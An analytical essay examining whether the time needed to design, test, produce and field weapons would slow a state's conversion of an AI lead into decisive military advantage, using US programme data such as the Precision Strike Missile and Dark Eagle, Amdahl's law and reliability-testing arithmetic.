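# How the need to build and test new weapons could slow a decisive AI advantage

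## The argument and the steps from idea to fielded weapon

Writers on AI and national security disagree about how quickly a lead in AI would turn into military power. Some expect the first state with superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, to overtake every rival's armed forces within a few years. Others point out that after designing a weapon, a state still has to build it, test it, produce it in quantity and train people to use it, and that a better designer does not necessarily shorten those steps.

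Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues forcefully for the first view in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects billions of automated scientists and engineers to develop a century's worth of military technology in less than a decade, so that "within a matter of years" older militaries would be "hopelessly outclassed". He draws a comparison with the 1991 Gulf War, in which, by his account, a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed over 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 in a 100-hour ground war. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could have a similar effect, and that if AI improved itself fast enough, a lead of months might be enough. He mentions "frictions that could slow things down", but doubts that they would save the side that is behind.

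The coalition's victory in the Gulf War is good evidence of what a lead in fielded weapons can do. But it is almost no evidence on the disputed question of how long it would take to turn a lead in AI into a lead in fielded weapons, because the coalition won with equipment that its factories had already delivered and its crews already knew how to use.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) are more guarded in *Superintelligence Strategy*, writing that advanced AI may produce a "superweapon". A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries while leaving nuclear deterrence intact, and one with a "strategic monopoly" would also overturn the nuclear balance. The technologies they suggest include a cyberweapon that destroys a country's critical infrastructure and sensors that make the ocean transparent and expose missile submarines. They also describe superintelligence as a way to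 "fast-track all future military innovation", and the objection about building and testing applies most strongly to this claim.

Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer, makes the opposing case in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He argues that highly trained human intelligence is now the hardest input to find at every stage of weapons development. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across all intellectual tasks, would make that input abundant. Laboratories, test ranges, production lines and the networks that carry data back from the battlefield would then become the scarce inputs. Lavelle still thinks military innovation could take weeks instead of decades, and he wants the United States to build the factories and ranges now. He also warns against counting on always having the best AI, because breakthroughs spread fast. Much of his article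 therefore concerns a world in which several countries have AGI and the fastest builder wins. If one state were far ahead, the same scarcity would slow it down.

### The basic terms

A decisive military advantage is superiority great enough that one state could defeat or coerce any rival with losses it would accept. This is a lower bar than the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", which *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes as enough to achieve "complete world domination". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a survey of positions in the debate, uses the same phrase for an advantage that the leader can keep indefinitely. A state might be able to coerce its rivals for two years without having such a lasting advantage.

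Against a nuclear power, the condition that victory come at an acceptable cost matters most. A rival with a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack, can do enough damage to make almost any victory unacceptable. The leader would need a disarming first strike, an attack meant to destroy all of the rival's nuclear weapons before they can be used, or a defence good enough to stop whatever survived.

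Two lengths of time matter throughout. The AI lead is how far one state's best AI systems are ahead of a rival's, measured in time. The fielding delay is the time between having a workable idea for a weapon and having enough of those weapons, and people trained to use them, to make a difference.

### From idea to fielded missile

The development cycle is the series of steps from military need to fielded weapon: research, design, prototype, testing, production and adoption. One example is the Precision Strike Missile, which has a required range of 400 kilometres and which the US Army fires from launchers it already owns. It is a fairly easy case because it replaces an older missile that did much the same job.

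The cycle starts with a need, in this case a way to hit distant targets when weather or danger keeps aircraft away. Writing the requirement and comparing ways to meet it is mental work. If the answer depends on a new propellant or a heat-resistant material, chemists have to do the physical work of making and measuring it. The programme then has to wait for approval. Under the procedure in the Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, one official decides whether a programme may enter its next phase, and the requirement, the budget and the programme plan have to stay aligned. The missile passed the first of these decision points, Milestone A, in March 2017, according to the Department of Defense's 2021 report on the programme.

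Design is the most purely intellectual step, so design automation (software that produces or improves engineering designs with little human work) should help most here. But in the American procedure, firms build prototypes while they are still drawing up the preliminary design, and use what they learn in the complete design. For a missile, technicians have to cast a rocket motor, wait for the propellant to cure and fire the motor on a stand. The programme reached Milestone B, the decision to begin full development, in September 2021, four and a half years after Milestone A. The critical design review, where officials examine the detailed design, followed two months later.

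In developmental testing, engineers look for faults in a weapon, fix them and check that it meets its specification. In operational testing, ordinary users try it in realistic conditions to see whether it works in combat. Planning a test and analysing its results are intellectual work, but each shot uses up a missile and time on a range. The Army ran the last eight qualification events for the new missile between November 2024 and April 2025, and soldiers ran their own limited test of it in December 2024. The full operational test lasted from May to September 2025. Ames (2025), in *Soldiers Complete Successful Flight Test Series*, reports that the Army launched four missiles during this test at White Sands, New Mexico, against targets 200 kilometres away.

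Four flights are a small sample for judging a weapon. DOT&E's *Precision Strike Missile (PrSM)* records that the Pentagon's operational test office had approved the Army's test plan but said the Army should pay for additional missiles, to raise confidence that it was testing enough of them. The number of missiles limited what the Army could learn, and better analysis of the same four flights could not have removed that limit.

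Production overlaps with testing. The Army approved the missile's entry into production in July 2025, in the middle of the operational test. A programme builds at a low rate at first, and the production ramp is the period in which output rises to the full planned rate. Engineers can plan the ramp at a desk, but carrying it out takes tooling, materials, suppliers and skilled workers, and reaching full rate requires a further decision. The Defense Department's 2021 plan had a single production decision in April 2025. The Army split it in two, with the full-rate decision due in early 2026. Janes, the defence publisher, reports that officials blamed a six-month delay to the full-rate decision on failures in the first phase of operational testing.

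The last step is adoption, in which crews train, planners develop tactics, and supply units learn what to carry. Some of this work is thinking, but much of it is practice by thousands of people. Lavelle adds that experience with a weapon can lead back to the first step, as with the P-51 Mustang fighter in the Second World War, which became fully effective only after pilots reported its poor range and altitude performance and engineers fitted a different engine. The Army expected the Precision Strike Missile to have a first usable capability in early 2026 and full capability a year later, about ten years after Milestone A.

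The missile's ten years were not unusual. The GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), a review by the US Congress's auditors, puts the average time for a major American programme to deliver a capability at over 12 years. But calendar dates are a poor guide to how much time a far more intelligent designer could save. The milestones alone don't show how much of the missile's ten years went on engineering at a desk, testing on the range, or waiting for money or approval. The missile was also developed in peacetime, without the urgency of war.

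### The bottleneck argument in six premises

The argument that building and testing weapons would hold back a leader in AI rests on the following premises. There are serious objections to each.

1. A decisive advantage requires new weapons. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, describes the most obvious exception, a "splendid first cyber strike", for which a state might need little beyond software.
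2. Much of the development cycle is something other than thinking. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, answers that aerospace work is mostly white-collar, and forecasts that AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s without any progress in robotics.
3. Physical tests are largely irreplaceable. Better designers may need far fewer of them, however, and a simulation that has passed validation, the checking of its predictions against physical measurements, might stand in for most of the rest.
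4. Manufacturers cannot scale up production quickly. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to multiply and bring on an industrial explosion, very fast growth of physical output once AI-run machines can build more such machines.
5. Institutions add delay that AI does not remove. Fear might remove it instead: Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, though impressed by the obstacles, judges that a total war against an equal would reduce most of them.
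6. The resulting delay is long enough to matter. If the leader's AI keeps pulling away while its factories catch up, the wait may change the date of its dominance and nothing else.

The argument fails if either its first or its last premise is false. If a state can win with software, the length of missile programmes does not matter, and if the delay is too short to change anything, its causes do not matter. Refuting only one of premises 3, 4 and 5 would shorten the delay but not eliminate it. If simulation replaced nearly every flight test, for example, the Army would still have to make the missiles and train the crews. A critic would have to refute all three premises to show that there would be no delay.

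Pimpale's denial of premise 2 is the most concrete, but he measures money, while the argument is about time. Using company filings from two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, he finds that research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, most of it for engineering and analysis. The tenfold fall in cost, by contrast, is a forecast, and neither figure measures how many months a programme would take. A cheap flight test still has to wait for a range, and Pimpale himself includes running experiments among the jobs that a human engineer would keep. Lower costs would save some time indirectly, though, since a programme that can afford thirty prototypes can try several designs at once and take less care to preserve each one.

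*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) includes a toy model in which an ordinary agent and a superintelligent one look for productive actions among useless ones. When the search is easy, the superintelligent agent finishes only 1.8 times as fast, because even random choices succeed soon enough. When three quarters of the options are useless, it finishes 7.5 times as fast, almost entirely because the ordinary agent wastes more time. The superintelligent agent needs 13 steps instead of 12. These numbers illustrate a mechanism and don't measure real weapons development, but it is plausible that intelligence removes wasted trials and leaves the necessary ones. Thirteen steps might take an afternoon if each is a software run, but they would take over a year if each is a missile shot that takes a month to prepare.

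One difficulty with premise 6 is that a delay that falls equally on both sides postpones the contest without narrowing the gap. Suppose, for illustration, that two states each need five years to field what their AI systems design, and that one has a two-year lead in AI. The leader still fields every weapon two years before its rival. Delay erodes the advantage only if the rival uses the time, for example to steal the designs or prepare countermeasures, or if the rival builds faster.

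### Delayed, or never decisive

People who cite the bottleneck may mean only that a decisive advantage would come later than the AI lead that made it possible. Lavelle's article fits this reading. He writes that the development cycle will accelerate under AGI, and that the militaries best at physical production "will hold a decisive edge". On this view, even a delay of a few years could matter a good deal, because it would give other governments time to negotiate or to protect their forces.

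The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum come close to a stronger claim, that the advantage would never become decisive. They doubt that any single step in AI capability would give a state dominance over a rival one step behind. To use their made-up numbers, the state might have to be at level 30 while the rival is at level 15. They also cite the view that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, which slow progress in robotics would make hard to produce quickly. Meanwhile, the rival could steal the leader's AI models, sabotage its projects or, at the extreme, fire missiles at its data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that none of these considerations is conclusive.

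Evidence about test ranges and factories is directly relevant to the modest claim. It supports the stronger claim only when combined with evidence about what rivals would do during the delay. Some reasons for thinking an advantage would never be decisive have nothing to do with manufacturing. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that even AGI "wonder-weapons" would not remove several limits on a state's ability to turn military capability into the political results it wants. One limit is nuclear deterrence. Luisa Rodriguez, summarising a podcast interview on the subject, says a state with a massive lead in AGI cannot fully impose its will so long as an adversary can answer an attack with a devastating nuclear strike. That would hold even if the leading state could build conventional weapons overnight.

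## How much time faster design could save

How much time faster design could save depends heavily on how a weapons programme's time is divided between thinking, testing and building. If most of it went on thinking, a state with far better AI could field new weapons much sooner than its rivals. But two thirds of the wait would remain even with instant design if thinking took up only a third of the time. There are good data on how long American programmes last, but much worse data on how that time is divided.

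### How long American programmes take

GAO measures the time from a programme's official start to initial operational capability, when some units have received the weapon and can operate and maintain it. Its 2026 assessment covers 75 major programmes on the traditional route. Forty-three had reached initial capability, after an average of 132 months, or 11 years. Another 17 had not, and were expected to take 149 months on average. The other 15 had no date to report, or had a classified one. GAO's headline average of over 12 years therefore matches the forecast for the unfinished programmes rather than the 11 years measured for the finished ones.

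The forecasts are probably too low. GAO found eight programmes that had postponed tests, reviews or production decisions without announcing a comparable delay to the weapon itself, and six more were still working out new delivery dates. (A story in Military Times, *Pentagon’s top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026), has a headline that mistakes the average duration for the average delay.)

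GAO's figures also exclude much of the research behind a weapon, which comes before the programme starts, and the production that follows initial capability. Initial capability can mean a unit or two, far fewer than would decide a war. The fielding delay for a typical major programme must therefore be longer than 11 years. AI might save years of the earlier research, but the state using it would still face years of production after initial capability.

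Programmes told GAO they were running late because of immature technology, faulty software and poor test results, among other things. GAO thinks the deeper problem is "linear" development, in which officials settle the requirements years in advance, engineers develop hardware and software separately through a series of milestones, and problems are discovered late. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* adds that the services have struggled to use feedback from troops and to share data.

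The Pentagon has a faster route for programmes that should finish within five years. Of the 40 programmes that GAO tracked on it between 2018 and 2025, 18 entered with technologies that were not ready. Shelby Oakley, a GAO director quoted by Military Times, says weapons are not arriving any faster because programmes use the route to develop technologies, when its purpose is to build a prototype or field something usable within two to five years. The Air Force's F-15EX fighter took the same route with proven technologies and reached full-rate production within five years. It is a new version of an aircraft from the 1970s, so its engineers had relatively little left to invent. But updating an old aircraft can still be slow. The programme to put new engines on the B-52 bomber is expected to take 14 years from its start to its first usable capability.

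The share of such a programme that consists of thinking varies enormously from one weapon to another. The Next Generation Operational Control System, which was to run the GPS satellites from the ground, is largely software. In late 2025, the Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling it after more than 13 years of work and over $7 billion in spending. Because there was little hardware to build, a much faster programmer could in principle have saved most of those years, provided that users had told it clearly what they needed.

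The first Columbia-class missile submarine is close to the other extreme. Its construction formally began in 2020, and the Navy plans to finish it in 2031 (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025, *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*). That is 11 years for construction alone, and GAO reports that the boat is at least 18 months behind its contracted delivery date. Designing the boat faster would not have shortened those years, although a design that was easier to build might have.

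The Precision Strike Missile falls somewhere between them. A little over half the time from Milestone A to its first usable capability came before the critical design review. Because design and prototype work overlapped, this suggests that design is a large part of the work but doesn't show how large.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that speeding up one part of a computation is worth less than people tend to expect, because the other parts still take as long as before. The formula that now carries his name works for any job whose steps follow one another. Let p be the share of the time that speeds up and s the factor by which it speeds up. The whole job then becomes faster by a factor of

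S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

The term 1 − p is the share of the original time taken by work that does not speed up, and p/s is the share still needed for the work that does. As design gets faster, s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero, and S approaches its upper limit of 1/(1 − p).

In an invented example, a 12-year programme spends five years on design and analysis, three on testing and four on building. Design and analysis take 5/12 of the time, so p is about 42 per cent.

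| What changes (illustration) | Design (years) | Testing (years) | Building (years) | Total (years) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 | 1x |
| Design 10 times faster | 0.5 | 3 | 4 | 7.5 | 1.6x |
| Design 100 times faster | 0.05 | 3 | 4 | 7.05 | 1.7x |
| Instant design | 0 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 1.7x |
| Design 10 times faster, testing and building twice as fast | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 4 | 3x |

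Making design ten times faster saves four and a half years. Making it ten times faster again saves another five months or so. At that point, a state would gain more from building twice as fast, which would save two years.

Suppose two states with capable AI start developing the same kind of weapon on the same day. The leader's AI designs 100 times faster than people do, and the rival's designs ten times faster. The leader would field its weapon about five months earlier. Its weapon might well also be better, which could matter more than the five months, but Amdahl's law covers only speed.

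This estimate depends on how much of the 12 years goes to design. If design took a quarter of that time, instant design would leave nine years. If it took half, which a generous reading of the missile's dates would allow, six years would remain. Instant design could cut the programme to two years only if design took five sixths of the time, which might be true of satellite control software but seems very unlikely for a submarine.

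Aschenbrenner forecasts a century of military technology in less than a decade, a speed-up of more than tenfold. If each generation of weapons had to wait for the one before, instant thinking alone could achieve this only if thinking took up more than 90 per cent of the cycle. His forecast needs faster building, skipped generations or both. He expects robots to speed up building, and a good enough designer might go straight to a weapon that human engineers would have reached only after several attempts.

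The 12-year example is too simple, in ways that could overstate how much time AI would save. It doesn't count waiting separately from work. If two of the five "design" years were spent waiting for approval or money, a tenfold faster designer would bring the total down to 9.3 years instead of 7.5. The example also has each stage start when the last one ends, whereas real stages overlap. When stages overlap, the finishing date depends on the critical path, the longest chain of tasks in which each has to wait for the one before. Speeding up a task that is not on that path saves no time. If engineers finish laying out a ship's wiring a year early but the shipyard is still waiting for the reactor, the ship is ready on the same day as before.

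### What design automation has done so far

Some software already designs hardware very quickly. Noyron, a program from the Dubai company LEAP 71, turns the required performance of a rocket engine into a design ready for manufacture. It applies physics and engineering rules that people have built into it, unlike a chatbot, which learns engineering from text. 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 Tests AI-Generated 20 kN Methalox Rocket Engines* reports that the company took two engines from specification to first firing in less than three weeks, with no direct human input to the designs. Each burned methane and liquid oxygen and produced about two tonnes of thrust. One had an ordinary bell-shaped nozzle, and the other was an aerospike, a less common type in which the exhaust flows along the outside of a central spike.

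These were test firings of real engines, which are better evidence than a computer's prediction of performance. There is also outside confirmation for an earlier engine. *LOX/Kerosene engine test for LEAP71* (2024), a notice from Airborne Engineering, the British firm whose test stand LEAP 71 used, reports that a Noyron engine produced 5 kilonewtons of thrust (about half a tonne) and completed a long burn. The trade article *LEAP 71’s AI-Designed Rocket Engine Passes First Hot-Fire Test* adds that the engine worked on the first attempt.

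Three weeks still understates the time needed to develop a weapon. It leaves out the time people spent building Noyron, although a state would need to build such software only once and could then use it for many engines. An engine that works on a test stand is also only one component of a missile. To be used in one, it would have to fit the airframe, survive storage and rough handling, and come off the production line in the same condition every time.

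LEAP 71's larger engines are taking longer than its small ones, which were designed, printed and fired within three weeks. According to TCT Magazine's *LEAP 71 commences two development tracks*, the company hoped to fire an aerospike of 200 kilonewtons before 2027 and a bell-nozzle engine of 2,000 kilonewtons by 2029. In March 2026 Aspire Space (2026), which wants the aerospike for the upper stage of its spacecraft, announced that a Shanghai company had printed it in one piece and that firing would follow later in the year. Part of the extra time is probably intellectual work, because LEAP 71 also set out to extend Noyron for the larger engines. But the delay also fits the pattern Amdahl's law predicts, since the software produces a drawing quickly at any size while larger engines are harder to print and test.

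The fastest aircraft project in this report is Venom, a small jet-powered demonstrator for an unmanned strike aircraft. Divergent (2026), which prints metal structures, announced that it had worked with the weapons start-up Mach Industries to take Venom from concept to flight in 71 days. Mach set the requirements and reused electronics and simulation software that had already flown on other aircraft. Divergent designed the structure digitally and printed the wings, fuselage, skins and control surfaces in large single pieces, replacing assemblies that can have hundreds of parts.

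The companies tested one flying prototype. They gave no figures for its speed, range or payload, and did not report that it had hit a target. The 71 days cover only the part of the cycle up to a first prototype flight, so they should not be compared with GAO's 11 years. The companies say much of the time saved on Venom came from reusing proven parts and from printing, which needs no special tooling, so faster design was not the main reason for the speed. This counts against the bottleneck argument, because a small team shortened physical steps that the 12-year example holds fixed. Divergent also plans to produce thousands of airframes a year, which is much harder than flying one.

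The most striking claim comes from China. Chen's *In China, AI warship designer did nearly a year’s work* reported in 2023 that a team funded by the Chinese military had used AI to lay out a warship's electrical system in about a day, with "100 per cent accuracy", and that people using advanced computer tools had needed 300 times as long. The research paper behind the story seems to be *先验规则和深度学习融合驱动的舰船电气图纸布局方法*, by Huang, Qin and colleagues. It describes a method for arranging and wiring electrical drawings, not for designing a whole ship, and combines rules taken from existing practice with deep learning. The 300-fold gain is the team's own claim, and it applies to drawings, so it doesn't show whether a ship wired that way would work.

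Under Amdahl's law, speeding up design alone can do little to speed up a whole programme. If the drawings took one year on the critical path of a 12-year programme, finishing them 300 times faster would make the programme 1.09 times as fast. Three years after Chen's story, automated design was still at an early stage in at least part of the Chinese industry. In China Daily's *Largest shipbuilder exploring automated design* (2026), Gu Yiqing, an engineer at China State Shipbuilding Corporation, says the company has begun exploring AI for ship design, and that getting its data into a form AI can learn from is "fraught with difficulties". Gu works on merchant ships, so naval designers may be further ahead.

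Researchers have also begun to use general-purpose language models in the field. UDLAP Observatorio Global's *AI is massively increasing China’s new weapon development speed* describes ChatBearing, a system from Chongqing University that combines language models with engineering software to design rolling bearings. Almost any machine that turns needs bearings, but designing them is a well-understood problem, so ChatBearing is weak evidence of a massive increase in the speed of weapons development.

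Pimpale, who expects AI to automate most engineering, concedes that it is much less capable in electrical and mechanical engineering than in software. He thinks its abilities there will catch up, because AI has so far improved at about the same rate in different fields. He cites two signs that AI companies are interested: Anthropic is training its models on electrical engineering, and it demonstrated 3D modelling when it released Claude Fable 5. Such a demonstration is weak evidence that a model can design a part that survives heat and vibration. But the forecast is about the mid-2030s, and AI's software engineering also looked immature not long ago.

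AI should do best where a computer can check the answer cheaply. Generous and colleagues, who work at or with the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, compare two ways of looking for a new codebreaking method. Half a dozen mathematicians might spend a year and perhaps a million dollars to produce one promising idea. AI agents could generate and test a thousand candidate algorithms in minutes for a few hundred dollars. These are rough estimates, not based on experiments. Most of the thousand candidates would be useless, but a tiny chance of success per attempt is enough if each failure costs almost nothing.

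They put the design of shaped charges, explosives that concentrate their force in one direction, in the same class of problem, but that is more doubtful. A computer can verify whether an algorithm has factored a number, but it can only predict what a shaped charge will do to armour, so engineers can check a design quickly only to the extent that they can trust the prediction. Materials raise the same difficulty. Generous and colleagues point out that AI found nearly 400,000 new stable inorganic compounds, which would have taken 160 years at the older rate of about 2,500 a year. Before any of them can go into a hypersonic missile, someone has to make it, shape it and heat it.

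### Why cheaper is not the same as faster

Pimpale's forecast of a tenfold fall in the cost of military hardware rests partly on the measured spending of two launch companies.

| Spending at Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace | Share of total | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 28–48% | mostly engineers' pay and analysis, plus propellant, test facilities and hardware |
| Administration | 21–22% | finance, legal work, contracts, compliance, business development |
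| Cost of revenues | 31–51% | technicians who weld, assemble and launch; manufacturing, quality and test engineers; materials and bought-in parts |

Amdahl's formula applies to costs as well as time, and it shows how demanding the forecast is. If AI made all research, development and administration free, one company would still have about 51 per cent of its costs and the other about 31 per cent. Total costs would fall by a factor of about two at the first company and a little over three at the second. For a tenfold reduction, the cost of revenues would also have to fall, about fivefold at the first company and threefold at the second.

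Pimpale argues that bought-in parts are expensive largely because of the engineering behind them. For example, a star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its camera sensor, housing and processor may cost only a few thousand. The rest is mostly research, development and testing to show that the part can survive launch and work in space, and makers sell too few star trackers to spread that cost thinly. If AI does the engineering for every supplier, the savings add up along the supply chain. Pimpale expects larger savings in defence than in commercial space, because defence firms spend more on documentation and pay more for staff with security clearances.

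This makes a large fall in cost more plausible, though tenfold still looks ambitious. But the star tracker also shows that time may not fall as much as cost. AI could write the qualification plan and analyse the results, which might account for most of the cost, but the device would still have to spend as long on a vibration table and in a vacuum chamber as the tests require.

A programme's wage bill covers everyone who works on it, but its length depends only on the tasks along the critical path. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a hundred engineers spend a year on analysis while one technician, on the same wage, spends that year running an engine to see how long it lasts. Replacing all the engineers with AI that costs almost nothing would cut the wage bill by about 99 per cent, but the programme would still take a year because of the engine test.

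A step can also be cheap but slow. A bearing that has to run for 5,000 hours takes almost seven months to test, however little the electricity costs. Running ten bearings at once would guard against a failure but would not shorten the test.

Cost may be the right measure for Pimpale's question, which is whether a leader could afford enough satellites, drones and interceptors to threaten a rival's nuclear forces. His answer depends on what each side pays to counter the other. When the leader would have these systems ready is a separate question.

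### Better designs also fail less often

The 12-year example counts design, testing and building as separate stages, which understates how much time AI could save. Much of the work in testing and building is fixing earlier design mistakes. When a missile fails a test, engineers spend months finding out why, technicians make new parts, and the team books the range again. The schedule counts all of this as testing, but a better designer could have prevented it.

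The reasons programmes give for their delays support this objection. Faulty software is a design failure that tends to show up in tests. The Navy's MQ-25, an unmanned aircraft for carriers, is 26 months late finishing its initial operational tests, and Military Times reports that design changes prompted by testing could delay it further. The Navy also started building its Constellation-class frigates before their design was stable. In November 2025, after years of trouble, it cut the order from 20 ships to two, by which time the programme had spent over five years in development. GAO's averages run from programme start to a delivered capability, so they leave out the years lost on programmes that never deliver. An AI system that could spot a hopeless design in its first month would save time that the 11-year figure does not include.

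To add this to the example, let r be the share of testing and building time that exists only because of design mistakes, and suppose the AI makes none. With design ten times faster, the programme takes 0.5 + 7 × (1 − r) years. That is the original 7.5 years if r is 0, 5.75 years if r is 0.25, and 4 years if r is 0.5, which matches the last row of the table above. In that last case, the whole threefold speed-up could come from better design, without faster factories or test ranges.

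So the value of r matters about as much as the original split, and the evidence on it is thin. Officials blamed test failures for a six-month delay to the Precision Strike Missile, which is about 5 per cent of the time since Milestone A. But that figure covers only one set of failures late in the programme and leaves out all earlier rework. The frigates suggest a much higher figure. LEAP 71's first engine worked at the first attempt, which suggests that good design software can bring failures close to zero for at least some hardware.

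Rocket engines of that size are familiar, though, and people have been recording how they fail since the 1940s, so Noyron could use rules that earlier engineers had learned from explosions. Designers have less to draw on when a weapon relies on an effect that nobody has used before. Weapons that might give one state a decisive advantage, such as sensors that can find submarines across a whole ocean, are more likely to be of that kind. A cleverer designer could avoid some of the failures in such a programme, but others would be the first evidence of how the weapon behaves.

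A state might also use better AI to design a far more advanced weapon in the same time, rather than the same weapon in less time. GAO complains that programmes on the fast route keep choosing technologies that are not ready, even when a proven one would get them there sooner. A leader looking for a decisive advantage has good reason to ask for the more advanced weapon, so r could stay high even though the designer has improved.

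Even a perfect designer would not remove the need for the first round of tests. Before testing, a design with no mistakes looks the same as one with a mistake nobody has noticed, including to the officers who have to rely on the weapon. In the example where r is one half, testing and building things that work the first time takes three and a half of the four remaining years.

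## Why new weapons are tested physically

Engineers test weapons for several reasons, and a better designer would help with some far more than others. The most familiar reason is to find faults that nobody predicted, since a calculation covers only the effects somebody thought to include. A recent example is Sentinel, the US Air Force's next intercontinental ballistic missile. The Air Force regards the missile itself as the most mature part of the programme, but GAO reports that several of its components had problems in ground tests that may force changes to the design and production.

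Tests also show how a weapon performs in the hands of the people who will use it. On the KC-46A tanker aircraft, a crew member steers the refuelling boom through a remote vision system. GAO found that the original system's poor sharpness and depth perception could lead operators to scratch stealth aircraft with the boom. An engineer measuring the picture might find nothing wrong, even if a tired operator at night would misjudge the distance by a metre. Rain, dust and cold also cause unexpected problems, and an enemy deliberately causes more by jamming, hacking and shooting back.

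Armed forces run operational tests as well as developmental ones because a weapon that meets its specification may still fail its users in combat. The first full flight of the Army's Dark Eagle missile, in December 2024, was not an operational test. The missile flew from an Army launcher under the control of an Army operations centre, but soldiers took so little part that the programme left their feedback out of its findings.

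A superhuman designer would help less with operational testing than with developmental testing, because operational results depend on ordinary crews and on an opponent trying to surprise them.

### How many successes are enough

Testers also want to know a weapon's reliability, the probability that it works when someone fires it. One success is weak evidence, because an unreliable missile can work once. Suppose a missile has reliability R. The chance that n independent shots all succeed is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. If that chance is very small and every shot succeeds anyway, the true reliability is probably higher than R. To show a reliability of at least R with confidence C, testers need enough shots to bring Rⁿ down to 1 − C. When every trial succeeds, the number of trials is

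n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R)

rounded up, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a reliability of 0.90 at 90 per cent confidence, this gives ln(0.10)/ln(0.90) = 21.9, or 22 trials. The table converts the numbers into calendar time at four illustrative rates of testing.

| Reliability to show, at 90% confidence | Trials, all successful | 2 a year | 12 a year | 50 a year | 1 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
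| 0.90 | 22 | 11 years | 22 months | 5 months | 22 days |
| 0.95 | 45 | 22.5 years | 3.8 years | 11 months | 45 days |
| 0.99 | 230 | 115 years | 19 years | 4.6 years | 230 days |

A single failure raises the three totals to 38, 77 and 388, and even a good missile can easily fail once. A missile with a true reliability of 0.95 is better than the 0.90 that the trials are meant to show, but it has only about a one-in-three chance of getting through 22 trials without a failure. At a true reliability of 0.99, the chance is 80 per cent. Better design therefore shortens testing even under this formula, because fewer programmes have failures that require extra trials.

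Weapons programmes vary widely in how many trials they can run. The Precision Strike Missile's operational test had four flights, which would show a reliability of only 56 per cent even if all of them succeeded. The Air Force plans 36 developmental flights of its new nuclear cruise missile, which would show 94 per cent if all succeeded. The Army expects to use up 240 test missiles in developing a replacement for the shoulder-fired Stinger. That many successes would show 99 per cent for a single design, but two companies are competing with different designs, so the Army can't pool their results.

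The formula assumes that the trials are independent and that the design stays the same. Twenty missiles from one batch, fired at one range in good weather, may share a weakness that appears only in freezing weather. When engineers change a part, the earlier successes count in full only if the change made no difference to reliability. A state's AI could propose improvements every week, but each one the state accepted would weaken the evidence from earlier shots, so the state would eventually have to stop changing the design to measure the missile's reliability.

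However, the formula counts only full trials. Engineers can also reduce the number of flights they need by firing a rocket motor on a stand, shaking the electronics and drawing on experience with older missiles. Simulation might reduce it a great deal more. An armed force can also accept less reliable missiles and fire two at each target. If each missile works 80 per cent of the time and the failures are independent, at least one of the two will work 96 per cent of the time. Showing 80 per cent reliability takes 11 straight successes, compared with 57 for 96 per cent. But firing two doubles the number of missiles to build, and it doesn't help if both have the same hidden fault.

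### The record of American hypersonic missiles

Hypersonic missiles fly at at least five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre in flight. The US Army and Navy are developing one together. A two-stage rocket carries a glide body to the edge of space, where it separates and steers towards the target. The Army's version, Dark Eagle, launches from a wheeled vehicle. The Navy calls its version Conventional Prompt Strike and plans to fire it from destroyers and submarines.

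According to k4i's unsigned online history, *Dark Eagle's Road to Operational Readiness*, the Army originally planned three flight tests before fielding its first battery in fiscal year 2023. In October 2021 the booster failed before it could release the glide body, so the test provided no evidence about how the glide body flies. GAO's *Navy Ship Modernization* (2026) traces later problems to missile production and to the fire control and software of the Army's launcher. Tests that produced no official result delayed the first launch from a destroyer by two years, to 2027.

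These causes are ordinary. GAO does not blame the aerodynamics of hypersonic flight, where a brilliant designer might be expected to help most. Better AI could have written better launcher software, but a production fault is harder to prevent through design work because it makes the missile differ slightly from the one engineers designed.

The failures also led the Army and Navy to stop making missiles until one had flown successfully. Officials told GAO that after these stops and starts the contractor no longer had the same people in the same jobs, so workers learned less from one production run to the next.

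The December 2024 flight was the first to succeed from launch to finish. In April 2025 the Navy flew the missile from a launcher that ejects it with compressed gas before the motor ignites, as a ship's launcher will. The two services flew it again in March 2026. That is about two flights a year, the slowest rate in the table. Each missile costs about $67 million, so 22 flights would cost roughly $1.5 billion and use more than three years of output at the current maximum of six or seven a year. Flying 230 times would take more missiles than the 224 the Navy intends to buy.

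Officials say the flights and simulations show that the Dark Eagle missile can meet its minimum requirements for range and accuracy. But the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) reports in *Long Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW)* that it still had too little data to judge whether the missile would be effective in combat, and did not expect enough until operational tests end in early 2027. The Army had not yet tested the system under combined physical, electronic and cyber attack. The early tests also did not include realistic targets, so they gave no direct evidence of how much damage the warhead does. DOT&E warns that, as a result, commanders may have to fire too many missiles at a target or may fail to achieve their objectives.

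A US general has since called the weapon ready to go, according to Forces News' *Much-delayed Dark Eagle hypersonic long-range missile ready to go, says US General*. He and DOT&E could both be right, because a crew can be ready to fire a missile before anyone knows how many it takes to destroy a bunker.

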